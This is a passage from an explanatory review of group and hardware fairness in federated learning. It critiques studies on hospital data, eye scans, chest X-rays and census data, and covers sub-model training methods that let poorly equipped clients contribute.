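The two hospitals also treat different populations. In the training data, 35% of Jacksonville's patients were African American, compared with 14% of Gainesville's, and 40% of Jacksonville's patients had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, compared with 16% of Gainesville's. A model that works worse in Jacksonville could therefore widen the overall racial gap.

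This happened on a small scale for one outcome, a long stay in intensive care. The pooled model had an AUROC of 0.89 at both hospitals when it used only information from before the operation. The federated model had an AUROC of 0.90 in Gainesville but 0.87 in Jacksonville, lower than the local Jacksonville model's 0.89.

About 49% of the African American patients in the training data were in Jacksonville, compared with 22% of other patients. Weighting the change in AUROC at each location by the share of each group treated there gives a rough estimate of the overall effect, a loss of about 0.005 for African American patients and a gain of about 0.003 for the others. By this estimate, federated training would have widened the racial gap in AUROC by less than 0.01.

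Jacksonville's data were harder to learn from because the main procedure code was missing for 36% of its operations, compared with 5% in Gainesville. Jacksonville also had less influence on the model, since weighting sites by their number of training operations gives it 26% of the weight. When Ren and colleagues reduced Gainesville's data to the size of Jacksonville's, Jacksonville's AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.89.

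The same change markedly reduced performance in Gainesville, and the researchers advise against balancing hospitals this way. But they had discarded nearly two-thirds of Gainesville's training data. A server can give Jacksonville more weight without discarding any records, which might reduce Gainesville's performance less.

### Eye scans from one hospital

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) created FairFedMed, a set of medical images for studying group fairness in federated learning. It includes eye scans from 16,681 patients at Massachusetts Eye and Ear, a Boston hospital. They used the scans to detect glaucoma and divided the patients among three simulated sites of similar size, with somewhat different mixes of race, sex, ethnicity and language. Overall, 76.9% of the patients were White, 14.7% Black and 8.4% Asian.

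The researchers also proposed a training method, FairLoRA. It starts from CLIP, a general model of images and text, and keeps CLIP's parameters fixed. Training adds a correction to them, which for a patient in group $g$ is

$$\Delta W = U S_g V$$

All groups share the large matrices $U$ and $V$, but each group has its own short list of scaling factors, $S_g$. The server averages $U$, $V$ and each group's list across the sites, so a site with few Asian patients can use scaling factors learned from Asian patients at other sites.

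The following figures show AUROC by race under FedAvg and FairLoRA at two of the three sites, first for flat images of the back of the eye and then for three-dimensional scans.

| Images | Site | Method | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | FedAvg | 0.815 | 0.786 | 0.719 |
| Flat | 2 | FairLoRA | 0.805 | 0.727 | 0.812 |
| Flat | 3 | FedAvg | 0.787 | 0.733 | 0.712 |
| Flat | 3 | FairLoRA | 0.819 | 0.710 | 0.788 |
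| 3D | 2 | FedAvg | 0.830 | 0.715 | 0.738 |
| 3D | 2 | FairLoRA | 0.913 | 0.783 | 0.822 |
| 3D | 3 | FedAvg | 0.812 | 0.726 | 0.744 |
| 3D | 3 | FairLoRA | 0.883 | 0.788 | 0.832 |

On 2D images, FedAvg performed worst for White patients, who made up three-quarters of the dataset, and on 3D scans it performed best for Asian patients, the smallest racial group. A group's size is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model will perform for it. The differences may arise because glaucoma is easier to recognise in some groups, or because the patients in one group have more advanced disease.

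FairLoRA improved performance for every group on 3D scans, though White patients gained more than Black patients. On 2D images, it raised AUROC for White patients by 0.093 and 0.076 at the two sites but lowered it for Black patients by 0.059 and 0.023. Black patients, who had the higher AUROC on these images without FairLoRA, had the lower AUROC with it.

The main fairness score nevertheless improved. Li and colleagues use a version of AUROC that falls as the groups move away from the overall figure:

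$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{AUROC}}{1 + \sum_g \left|\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_g\right|}$$

At site 2, the score for flat images rose from 0.657 to 0.730 because overall AUROC increased and the groups' results were, on balance, closer to it. The formula treats groups above and below average the same, so it cannot show that accuracy fell for Black patients. A hospital choosing between the two models would need each group's figures.

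Part of the benefit may also come from low-rank fine-tuning itself rather than the group-specific factors. In a separate comparison, ordinary low-rank fine-tuning without these factors improved the fairness score by 6% over a method that adjusts only CLIP's text prompts.

### How small groups distort the results

Hispanic patients seemed to gain most from FairLoRA. On 2D images, FedAvg had an AUROC of 0.627 for Hispanic patients at site 2 and 0.621 at site 3, compared with 0.782 and 0.731 for non-Hispanic patients. FairLoRA raised the AUROC for Hispanic patients to 0.753 at site 2 and 0.861 at site 3.

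But only 3.7% of the patients were Hispanic, so the test data included about 120 of them, or about 40 per site. With 20 sick and 20 healthy patients, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.15. The paper's margins are much narrower, probably because they measure differences between training runs on the same patients.

The results by language are even less certain, and they don't show whether the model works worse for Spanish speakers. Spanish speakers were 1.6% of the dataset, so there were only about 50 in the test data across all three sites. On 3D scans, FedAvg's AUROC was 0.054 lower for Spanish speakers than for English speakers at site 2, but 0.100 higher at site 3. At site 3, three methods had an AUROC of exactly 0.875 for Spanish speakers in every run, which can happen when a test includes only a few patients.

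Larger collections have the same problem. *Fair Evaluation of Federated Learning Algorithms for Automated Breast Density Classification* (2024) describes a competition with 4,904 test cases from three sites. White patients account for 3,922 of them and Black patients for 674. There are 83 Asian patients, 13 of them at one site, and two American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Two patients are too few to measure how well a model works for that last group.

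### Chest X-rays from two institutions

The second part of FairFedMed combines 10,000 chest X-rays from each of two public American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Li and colleagues call this a real-world federation because the images come from two institutions, but it too was a simulation because the institutions did not train the model themselves. The researchers chose images so that 40.5% from each collection showed disease, which makes the comparison cleaner but less representative of ordinary practice.

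On the MIMIC-CXR images, the method that adjusts only text prompts had an AUROC of 0.709 for Black patients and 0.817 for White patients. FairLoRA raised these to 0.823 and 0.856, narrowing the gap from 0.108 to 0.033. The gap between women and men narrowed from 0.041 to 0.013, with women ahead under both methods. The age gap hardly changed, with patients over 60 behind younger ones by 0.054 under the text-prompt method and 0.047 under FairLoRA.

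Here FairLoRA improved results for every group and mostly narrowed the gaps, in contrast to its effect on the flat eye images. The results include no comparison with FedAvg or a pooled model. For the eye scans, the researchers did compare FairLoRA with and without federation, and found average gains of 1% to 3% over local training in overall AUROC, the fairness score and the groups' own results. Without a pooled model, we cannot tell how much of the remaining gap comes from federated training and how much was already in the data.

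### Larger datasets, smaller gaps

Federation can help a minority simply by supplying more examples. Poulain, Bin Tarek and Beheshti predicted deaths in four simulated federations of five clients each in *Improving Fairness in AI Models on Electronic Health Records* (2023). Two federations used artificial patients generated by the program Synthea, and each client represented a US state. The other two divided 14,857 real intensive-care patients from one Boston hospital among five clients, randomly in one federation and unevenly in the other.

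The gap was measured as the standard deviation of detection rates across five racial and ethnic groups. Zero would mean the model detected the same share of deaths in each group.

| Patients | Gap, local | Gap, FedAvg | Worst group detected, local | Worst group detected, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most populous states | 0.184 | 0.102 | 36.8% | 44.1% |
| Five dissimilar states | 0.225 | 0.064 | 25.8% | 57.2% |
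| Boston, random split | 0.088 | 0.051 | 63.1% | 68.9% |
| Boston, uneven split | 0.110 | 0.049 | 64.4% | 73.5% |

Federated training reduced the gap in all four cases, by 42% to 72%. The largest reduction was among the dissimilar states, where some local models were trained on very few patients from some groups. The simulated Maine had 2,807 White patients but only 26 Asian and 29 Hispanic patients, while New Mexico had 2,453 Hispanic patients. In the uneven Boston split, three of the five clients had no Hispanic patients.

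Ordinary federated learning would probably show larger gaps than these results do, because the models also used adversarial debiasing, which trains the main model to make a patient's race harder for a second model to predict. Poulain and colleagues did not train a model on pooled data, so the table cannot show whether pooling would have reduced the gaps further. The patients are also artificial, and the program that generated them may not reproduce the ways in which real records differ by race.

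In *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss*, Alam, Littlefield and colleagues (2026) compared federated and pooled training for models that outline bones in X-rays. They divided X-rays of 761 hips and 707 knees, one per patient, among simulated sites. They measured accuracy by intersection over union, which is the area that the model's outline shares with an expert's, divided by the total area that the two cover. They then compared accuracy across White and Black men and women.

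In several configurations, the federated models matched or exceeded the best pooled ones. The best federated version weighted sites by performance and trained first on a small, demographically balanced set of images, then gradually added the rest. It had the highest average accuracy and the smallest differences between groups. Because Alam and colleagues changed the training as well as the federation, their result shows that a federated model can be as fair as a pooled one, but not that federation makes a model fairer.

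One of the study's measures, the skewed error ratio, can make small gaps look large. It divides the worst-served group's error by the best-served group's. If accuracy is 0.94 for one group and 0.95 for another, the errors are 0.06 and 0.05 and the ratio is 1.2, even though accuracy differs by only 0.01. The test set was also small. It held a fifth of the patients, with about 150 hips and 140 knees divided among four groups. The significance tests covered overall accuracy and not the differences between groups, so those differences may partly be due to chance.

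A larger comparison covers hospitals rather than patient groups. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) reports that 24 of 25 centres had a higher AUROC after federated training than after training alone, and that the standard deviation between centres fell from 0.029 to 0.020. This is evidence of better client fairness. The analysis also compared regions of England, but neither comparison measures group fairness.

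### How one client's bias can spread

Averaging can also spread a bias from a few clients to the rest. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, studied this with US census data on income, health insurance coverage and employment. They treated the 50 states and Puerto Rico as 51 clients, each with 1,000 training and 2,000 test records. They also ran a test on celebrity photographs. None of the data were medical, and the federation was again a simulation.

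The mechanism is easiest to see with a single parameter that controls how much a prediction depends on a person's sex. Suppose that four states have equal weight. After local training, three of them return a value of 0.1 and the fourth, whose data contain a strong bias, returns 0.9. The shared value is

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9}{4} = 0.3$$

The federated model is fairer than the one the most biased state would have trained alone, but it depends on sex three times as much as the models the other three states would have trained themselves.

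In the real experiment, 104 of the neural network's 1,792 parameters acted directly on a person's sex. Local training in biased states increased these parameters, and averaging passed the increase to all participants. To test the mechanism, Chang and Shokri multiplied the 104 parameters in the trained income model by 0.1. The gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by 10 instead raised the gap to 0.96.

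They also removed each state's update from the average in every round and measured how the other states' gaps changed. Removing a biased state's update tended to make the model fairer in other states. This is better evidence than the strong correlation they report between a state's own bias and its benefit from joining, because they calculate the benefit by subtracting the federated gap from the local gap. A state whose local gap happens to be large will therefore automatically tend to show a large benefit.

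The final model was less fair than a pooled one on some tasks but not on others. Each gap below is the largest difference in equalized odds between any two groups.

| Task and groups | Local | Pooled | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health coverage, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
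| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age in photographs, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

The claim that federated learning adds bias holds for some tasks but not others. Federated training gave larger gaps than pooling for income and for the photographs. For health coverage and employment, its gaps were about the same as with pooling or slightly smaller, and well below those of the local models. The racial gaps are hard to interpret because they compare the best- and worst-served of several groups. Some groups would have had very few members in a state's 2,000 test records, so a few people could change the gap a great deal.

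All 51 clients had the same amount of data and took part in every round. Federated training therefore widened some demographic gaps without any client being slow, late or absent. FedNova, which corrects for unequal numbers of local steps, showed a similar pattern to FedAvg, as expected if the bias comes from something other than unequal steps.

Unequal hardware could make this kind of bias better or worse. In the example, the shared value rises from 0.3 to 0.37 if one of the three less biased states misses the deadline, and falls to 0.1 if the biased state does. The effect of losing a client depends on how its data would have changed the model, and a poorly equipped hospital can have biased records too.

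### The missing link between computing power and demographic gaps

There is a gap between the studies of phones and the studies of patients. Researchers who vary client speed or participation mostly use data that identify neither race nor income. For example, *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (2024) raises the concern that people with faster phones tend to have higher socioeconomic status, but its experiments use handwritten characters, small photographs and posts from a programming forum. Maeng and colleagues report results by device tier, as does *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*.

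The medical studies record race, sex and age, but they simulate clients that are equally fast. Ren and colleagues list differences in hospitals' computing capacity among the practical problems they did not test. Taik and colleagues argue that clients serving minority populations are especially likely to lack data and computing power, but that does not show how the shortage affects the model.

One test in *FairFedMed* comes close to simulating unequal compute. Li and colleagues trained the model on 3D eye scans with either all three sites or two randomly chosen sites in each round. With two sites, AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.842 for Hispanic patients and from 0.828 to 0.824 for others. The larger fall for Hispanic patients would be expected if the model's performance for them depends on fewer examples, but that fall is smaller than the variation between runs. The sites also missed rounds at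 random, whereas a slow hospital would miss more rounds than the others.

The missing experiment would keep the patients and their data the same and change only the computers. It needs several hospitals with different populations, and four versions of the federated model:

1. Every hospital has an equally fast computer.
2. The hospitals that treat most of the minority patients have slow computers.
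3. The same number of slow computers go to hospitals chosen at random, with about the same total loss of training.
4. The hospitals from the second version take no part.

Researchers would also train local and pooled models on the same data. They would test every version on the same patients and report detection rates for each group within each hospital. If $D$ is a group's detection rate, the effect of slow hardware on the gap is

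$$(D_{\text{majority}} - D_{\text{minority}})_{\text{slow}} - (D_{\text{majority}} - D_{\text{minority}})_{\text{equal}}$$

Suppose the performance gap between groups is 4 percentage points with equal computers, 9 points when the minority's hospitals are slow, and 5 points when random hospitals are slow. Slow hardware at the minority's hospitals has then widened the gap by 5 points, 1 from less training in general and 4 from losing training on the minority's data in particular. If the pooled model also has a 4-point gap, the gap seen with equal computers existed before the federation, and faster computers would not remove it.

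The test set would have to include many minority patients with the disease. If two versions of the model disagree about 10% of these patients, about 860 of them are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point change in their detection rate at the 5% significance level. The FairFedMed eye data have about 240 Black glaucoma patients for testing, enough to detect a change of about 6 points, but the Hispanic group is far too small for such a comparison.

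There might be enough Florida records for a first attempt. If the test patients resemble those in the training data, about 1,600 of the test operations were on African American patients who then had a long stay in intensive care. If FedAvg makes the same number of passes over the data at both hospitals, the formula for unequal local steps gives Jacksonville an effective weight of about 11% in the limit of a small learning rate. That weight falls to 2.5% if Jacksonville's computer finishes only a fifth of its steps, and rises to 39% if Gainesville's computer does so instead.

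With only two hospitals, researchers could not separate the effect of race from Jacksonville's other differences, such as its missing procedure codes. A larger federation would reduce this problem. The slow computers should also match machines that hospitals have, because a severe enough artificial slowdown can produce almost any effect.

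## Can training be redesigned so that poorly equipped clients contribute fully?

Several methods let weak machines join training that they otherwise couldn't handle, but researchers have yet to show that any of them gives the data on those machines as much influence as it would have on a good computer. FedNova corrects for clients that take fewer local steps, provided that the whole model fits in their memory. If it doesn't, the server can give weak clients only part of the model to train, or choose a smaller model for everyone. Other methods give slow clients more weight, or make up for a type of data that a client doesn't collect, such as electrocardiograms.

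### Nested sub-models

*FjORD* (Horváth, Leontiadis et al., 2021) proposed giving each client a sub-model that suits its machine. Its method, ordered dropout, numbers the units in each layer of the neural network, and a client with a width limit of $p$ trains only the first $\lceil pK \rceil$ of a layer's $K$ units.

Suppose the three hospitals from the first example train a network with ten units per layer. Hospital A can train all ten units in each layer, Hospital B the first six and Hospital C the first two. Most of a network's parameters are weights that connect a unit in one layer to a unit in the next. Each pair of adjacent layers has 100 such weights. Hospital A trains all of them, Hospital B trains 36 and Hospital C trains four. The number of weights falls with the square of the width, so Hospital C, with a fifth of the width, does about a twenty-fifth of the work.

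The server averages each weight over the hospitals that trained it, in proportion to their numbers of images:

| Weights between two layers | Number | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among units 1 and 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Others among units 1 to 6 | 32 | 0.842 | 0.158 | none |
| All others | 64 | 1 | none | none |

FjORD also varies the width during local training. At each step, a client picks a random width up to its limit, so Hospital B sometimes trains only two or four units per layer. The first units thus learn to work without the rest, and developers can later cut the finished model down for a weak device without retraining it. In an optional step called self-distillation, each client's smaller sub-models are also trained to match the outputs of its largest one. This takes more computation, so Horváth and colleagues suggest it mainly for clients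 that are short of memory or bandwidth.

The savings are large for a large network. ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, has 11 million parameters and needs 555 million multiplications per image. At a fifth of the width, these fall to 456,000 and 23 million, about 4% of each. At four bytes per parameter, the upload shrinks from 44 megabytes to 1.8. A small network for handwriting keeps 5,000 of its 26,000 parameters, about 19%, because FjORD leaves the size of the input and output unchanged.

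On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FjORD was 1.5 to 34.9 points more accurate than a method that drops random units, depending on the model's width. The differences were larger at widths where the other method worked badly. FjORD was 3.0 points more accurate on the photographs, and 2.7 on handwriting, than the best model that method produced at any width.

The researchers split the photographs at random, so the weak clients' data resembled the other clients' data. They expected FjORD to increase the representation of demographic groups that tend to own low-tier devices. However, they assigned the device tiers themselves and did not report results for any such group.

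### The weights that weak clients never train

In the ten-unit example, 64 of the 100 weights learn only from Hospital A's patients. Alam, Liu and colleagues (2022) object in *FedRolex* that fixed sub-models train different parts of the network on different data, which is most harmful when clients' data differ widely. In Meta's RF2 simulator, narrower models on weak devices caused far more unfairness when users' tastes were strongly linked to their devices, which is some evidence for this objection.

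FedRolex addresses this with a rolling window. Hospital C trains units 1 and 2 in one round, units 2 and 3 in the next, and so on, returning to the start after ten rounds. According to *FedPLT* (2026), a later paper on training parts of a model, this scheme reduces the bias because every unit eventually receives updates from clients with diverse data.

Rolling eventually lets Hospital C train every unit, but not every weight between units. The window covers the same positions in both layers, so Hospital C only trains weights between units that are at most one position apart (counting units 10 and 1 as neighbours). There are 30 of these, a clear improvement on the four it would train without rolling, but its patients still have no influence on the other 70, however long training lasts. *FedFIbOS* (Afzal, Deng and Zhang, 2026) points out this gap. Hospital B's wider window eventually reaches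 all 100 weights.

Hospital C also still trains only four weights per round. Rolling spreads this work over more of the network, so Hospital C trains each of the network's 30 weights in only one or two rounds out of ten. In the earlier two-parameter example, alternating in this way helped the slow client only a little.

### Choosing the parameters that matter most

FedFIbOS, one of the newest sub-model methods, selects parameters by how much they matter to each client's data. It measures this by Fisher information, the average squared slope of the loss with respect to a parameter:

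$$F_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

If raising a parameter slightly would increase the error for one patient and reduce it equally for another, the two slopes average to zero. Their squares don't cancel, so the parameter still gets a high score. The server keeps a running average of each client's scores and sends that client the highest-scoring parameters that fit on its machine. Clients calculate slopes during training anyway, so the scores need no extra passes over the data.

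This is a better answer to the objection than rolling, since the parameters that a weak client leaves to others should be those that matter least to its own patients. The main uncertainty is whether the client can tell which parameters those are. Afzal and colleagues analyzed the scores only for parameters already in the client's sub-model, so their analysis doesn't show that a client would discover an important parameter it had never trained. In proving that the choice is optimal, they also assume that ranking parameters by Fisher information gives the same order as a more exact score, and they acknowledge that their measurements do not establish this.

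The experiment used ResNet-18 and 100 simulated clients. Four in five clients trained a quarter of the model or less, and one in five trained only a sixteenth. The table shows the shared model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each client had photographs from five classes or from only two.

| Method | How it chooses a sub-model | Five classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeteroFL | Fixed, like FjORD | 70.4% | 34.4% |
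| FedRolex | Rolling window | 61.1% | 39.0% |
| FIARSE | Largest parameter values | 77.9% | 59.9% |
| FedFIbOS | Fisher information | 90.1% | 92.3% |

FedFIbOS won every comparison of this kind, including on the harder, 100-class CIFAR-100, where it reached 54% and the older methods at most 44%. Oddly, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly as the data became more uneven, although uneven data usually lower a shared model's accuracy and did so for all the older methods. Its lead over FIARSE at two classes is 32 points, far more than the roughly 10% given in the abstract. The comparison does not include a run in which every client trains the full model, which would have shown how much accuracy there was to recover.

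The method also has practical drawbacks. Each client uploads its scores along with its update, which roughly doubles the upload. The server needs each client's scores separately, so it cannot use secure aggregation, which reveals only sums. The chosen parameters can also be scattered across the network, and ordinary processors gain little speed from skipping scattered weights, as Horváth and colleagues noted of an earlier pruning method. FjORD avoids this problem by removing whole blocks.

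### How much accuracy do sub-models cost?

In *Capacity Confounds and Coverage Guarantees in Adaptive Sub-model Federated Learning*, Moayedikia and Troncoso Lora (2026) compared several methods under the same conditions. They simulated 20 clients with width limits of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and repeated each test three times.

| Training method | Average width | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten characters |
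|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone trains the full model (FedAvg) | 100% | 88.2% | 85.5% |
| FjORD without self-distillation | about 41% | 75.5% | 79.6% |
| Random widths | 49% | 74.6% | 77.4% |
| Nobody trains more than half the width | 44% | 54.5% | 9.4% |

With FjORD, the federation's accuracy was 13 points lower on photographs and 6 points lower on handwriting than with full-model training. In the last row, no client trained the outer half of each layer, so those weights kept their random starting values but still affected every prediction. As the rest of the network changed, accuracy on handwriting fell from a peak of 82.2% to 9.4%. A federation that uses nested sub-models therefore needs either at least one client that can train the whole network or a smaller network.

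The study also tested whether a server can identify clients with unusual data and give them larger sub-models. The server measured how far each client's update was from the average. In all six runs, this distance mainly reflected the width of the client's sub-model, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.84, because small sub-models produce unusual updates whatever data they train on. After adjustment for width, the distance gave no useful indication of whose data were unusual. Choosing widths at random worked just as well as this method on the images and better on a set of Shakespeare's plays. So when a hospital with a weak computer sends an unusual update, the server can't easily distinguish the effect of the hospital's patients from that of its computer.

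For a client that lacks the memory to train the full model, the practical alternative to training a sub-model is to be left out. *CoCoFL* (Pfeiffer, Rapp and colleagues, 2022) compared these two options on data that included photographs, chest X-rays and text. It tested convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and Transformers, the kind behind large language models. In many settings, existing sub-model methods were no more accurate than excluding weak devices, and in some settings with uneven data they were worse. A weak client may thus use its time and battery on training without improving the shared model.

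Excluding weak clients could raise average accuracy and still harm their users, so average accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether to include them. But Pfeiffer and colleagues found that sub-models also learned poorly from the weak devices' own data. They attribute this partly to the sub-models' small size, which makes their updates less relevant to the full network.

### Keeping the whole network on every device

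CoCoFL instead keeps the full network on each device but trains only some of its layers each round. It freezes the others and stores them at lower precision, using one byte per parameter instead of four. If Hospital C trained a tenth of its 100-million-parameter model this way, the parameters would take up 130 megabytes instead of 400. The upload would shrink to 40 megabytes and take 40 seconds on its connection. Freezing most layers also reduces the memory that training needs for intermediate results.

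How much computation a client saves depends on which layers it trains. Adjusting an early layer requires tracing the error back through every later layer, including frozen ones. If the client trains only the last layers, the frozen layers before them only pass the data forward. Each device chooses its layers to suit its own limits. The coarser format made computation up to four times faster.

Hospital C would still have no influence on the layers it always froze. Unlike a client training a narrow sub-model, however, it would measure its errors using the whole network, so its update would fit the model the server is training. This requires enough memory to hold the whole network, at least in compressed form.

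Clients can also share predictions instead of parameters, which lets each one train any model its machine can handle. *A Survey on Model-heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes FedMD, an early version. Every client runs its model on the same public dataset and uploads the scores for each class. The server averages the scores, and the clients train their models to match the averages before returning to their private data. For 5,000 public images and ten classes, the upload is 200 kilobytes regardless of model size.

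The public data have to resemble the clients' private data. This is a serious weakness for an underrepresented population, because a group missing from well-equipped hospitals may well be missing from public datasets too. Newer methods generate artificial examples instead, but Fan and colleagues note that the generator can perform poorly when clients' data differ greatly.

### A small model for everyone

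A model small enough for the weakest machine avoids these problems because every client can train all of it. The UK hospitals did this with a network of about 300 parameters on a Raspberry Pi. *Equitable Federated Learning with NCA* (Lemke, Konstantin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to medical images, with a model meant for cheap smartphones.

The FedNCA system uses a neural cellular automaton. Each point in the image has a short list of numbers, which a tiny network updates based on the neighbouring points. The model applies one such network 20 times to a low-resolution version of the image, which spreads information across the whole picture. It then applies a second network 40 times at full resolution to outline an organ. Because each network is reused at every point and every step of its stage, the model needs few parameters and takes up only 284 kilobytes. Hospital C could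 upload it in about 0.3 seconds, compared with 400 seconds for the model in the first example.

The researchers tested FedNCA on outlining the liver in fetal ultrasound images and the lungs in chest X-rays. They used the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two areas. FedNCA scored 74% on ultrasound and 78% on X-rays, about the same as U-Net and TransUNet, two much larger networks. The researchers report that FedNCA needs nearly 500 times less communication than U-Net and has 5,000 times fewer parameters. These two figures are inconsistent if both models store parameters in the same format.

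The test used very little data. Five clients divided 51 ultrasound patients among them, and 25 X-ray images, five each. Having so few examples puts large networks at a disadvantage, so they might outperform the small model with a realistic amount of data. The researchers also split the patients at random, so the test does not show whether such a small model can learn the patterns of several different populations at once, which a larger network has more capacity to do.

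One pass over the training data took a few seconds at most on five phones and tablets costing €119 to €264. However, Lemke and colleagues told the conference's reviewers they had not done a full training run on smartphones because suitable Android software was lacking. The reviewers scored the paper 1, 4 and 5 out of 6. The most critical reviewer saw little new beyond an existing model and objected that the researchers had tested the parts of the system separately. Another wanted error margins, and a third noted the small number of images and the lack of clinical testing. The conference accepted the paper, and the researchers said they were planning tests with more varied data.

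### Giving slow clients more weight

In asynchronous training, fast clients dominate because they upload more often, and discounting stale updates makes this worse. Gao, Mavromatis and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating System Bias in Resource Constrained Asynchronous Federated Learning Systems*, adjust for both. The server collects a few uploads in a buffer and gives an upload from client $n$ the weight

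$$\beta_n = \frac{|D_n|\, e^{s_n/f_n}}{\sum_b |D_b|\, e^{s_b/f_b}}$$

Here $|D_n|$ is the client's number of training examples and $f_n$ is how often it has uploaded to the current buffer. The freshness $s_n$ is 1 for an update based on the latest model and falls as the update gets older. In the experiments, $s_n$ was $1/\sqrt{k+1}$ for an update $k$ versions old.

Suppose the buffer holds three uploads from two clients with equal amounts of data. The fast client has sent two fresh uploads, so its exponent is 1/2. The slow client has sent one that is three versions old, so its freshness is 0.5 and its exponent is also 1/2. Each upload gets a weight of one third. If the server weighted uploads by freshness alone, the slow client's share would be only 20%. A plain average would also give it a third, so the correction here only cancels the penalty for staleness.

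The formula's effect is also limited. Its exponent is always between 0 and 1, so with equal data, one upload can never count more than 2.72 times as much as another. If one client uploads three times while another uploads ten times, each of the first client's uploads would need to count 3.33 times as much for the two to have equal influence. The formula also counts uploads only within the current buffer, and cannot help a slow client in the many buffers that contain none of that client's updates.

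Gao and colleagues first showed how much the problem depends on which clients hold which data. They simulated ten clients, five of them slow, training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Accuracy was almost as high as with evenly spread data when the fast clients had all ten classes and the slow ones had three, but it was the lowest of all the settings when this was reversed.

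This experiment is one of the few that link hardware to data, but the researchers tested their correction in a different one, with classes spread at random. There it improved accuracy by more than 10% over Meta's Papaya and 19% over FedAsync, an older method. Part of the gain could come from another change, which sends clients the latest model as soon as they upload so they never sit idle. The results cover only overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the slow clients benefited.

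### Weighting by type of hardware

*Hardware-Sensitive Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Talukder, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairHetero, a method that lets clients train sub-models and gives extra weight to clients that the model serves badly. It groups clients by the size of the sub-model they can train. The setting $q_m$ evens out results among clients in the same group, and $q$ evens them out between groups. With $q_m = 0$, a group whose average loss is $F_m$ affects the shared model in proportion to $F_m^{\,q}$. For example, if a well-equipped group's loss is 0.2 and a poorly equipped group's is 0.4, the two groups have equal influence at $q = 0$. The poorly equipped group's share rises to two thirds at $q = 1$ and 89% at $q = 3$.

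The researchers emulated five hardware groups on four standard image and text datasets. The weakest groups trained 6% to 13% of the parameters. FairHetero reduced the variance of loss across clients by up to 30% compared with existing methods, while average performance stayed similar or improved. Raising $q$ helped the weak groups at first, with little loss for the strong ones, but raising it too far made results worse for everyone. On the two main image datasets, this happened above a $q$ of about 10.

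A client with a small sub-model may have a high loss because the sub-model is too simple or because the client's data are unusual. Giving the client extra weight helps more in the second case. The extra weight increases the data's influence on the part of the network that the client trains, but the data still have no influence on the rest.

Talukder and colleagues also do not aim for equal performance, because they expect clients with better hardware to get better results. That may be acceptable for a keyboard app whose users run different versions of a model on their phones, but it is harder to defend for diagnosis, where a patient would get worse care because the hospital has an old computer. A hospital that can train only a small sub-model might still be able to use the full model, since using a model takes less memory than training it.

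### Clients that lack a type of data

A hospital can also be poorly equipped in what it is able to measure. In *FedCoRe*, Roth, Xu and Cnudde (2026) consider hospitals without electrocardiograms (ECGs) or chest X-rays. A hospital that has ECGs runs a finished prediction model twice on each patient, with and without the ECG, and trains a small correction module to predict the difference from the patient's other data. The server averages these modules, counting only hospitals that have such pairs. A hospital without ECGs then adds the correction to its own predictions:

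$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell^{-} + \alpha\, C(h^{-})$$

Here $\ell^{-}$ is the model's output without the ECG, $h^{-}$ is its internal summary of the remaining data, and $C$ is the correction module. The correction strength $\alpha$ is chosen using a separate set of validation patients. If no correction helps them, $\alpha$ is zero and the predictions don't change.

The researchers simulated four clients using records of 13,914 hospital visits from MIMIC, a public American collection, and predicted which patients' breathing would deteriorate within 48 hours. Hiding the ECGs lowered AUROC from 0.663 to 0.578. The averaged correction raised it by 0.0415, recovering 49% of the loss. The 95% confidence interval for this gain is wide, from 0.002 to 0.078, because breathing deteriorated in only 42 of the 2,081 test visits.

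A second version also let the server choose among corrections from individual clients, and reached 0.724, higher than the model had scored with the ECGs. Roth and colleagues conclude that this version was improving the classifier generally rather than recovering the missing ECG. Part of the 49% could also come from general improvement. The module receives only the patient's other data, so it cannot supply information found only in the ECG. Training a correction without any ECGs would show how much of the gain depends on the hospitals that have them.

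The results for X-rays are a further reason for caution. When the researchers hid the X-rays of patients who had them, the correction recovered an average of 53% of the lost AUROC over five runs, but the confidence interval excluded zero in only two of those runs. For patients at the simulated clients who had no X-ray among their inputs, the validation step rejected the correction. In the ECG test, it also rejected every correction when no client had all three types of data.

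Specialised methods are not always necessary. *Multimodal Federated Learning under Dual-Axis Modality Missingness* (2026) compares several on ADNI, an Alzheimer's disease dataset in which some data types are naturally missing. The paper reports macro-F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every class equally. When the available data types differed strongly between clients, the paper's own method, Flux, scored 0.533, compared with 0.516 for FedAvg and 0.529 for FedProx, a standard variant that keeps clients' models close to the shared one. These differences are within the variation between runs. Two other specialised methods did much worse, at 0.419 and 0.203.

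FedCoRe also does not help a hospital with a weak computer, because the hospital has to run the whole model before it can apply the correction. The model used in FedCoRe's X-ray tests, Qwen3-VL, has 8 billion parameters.

### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

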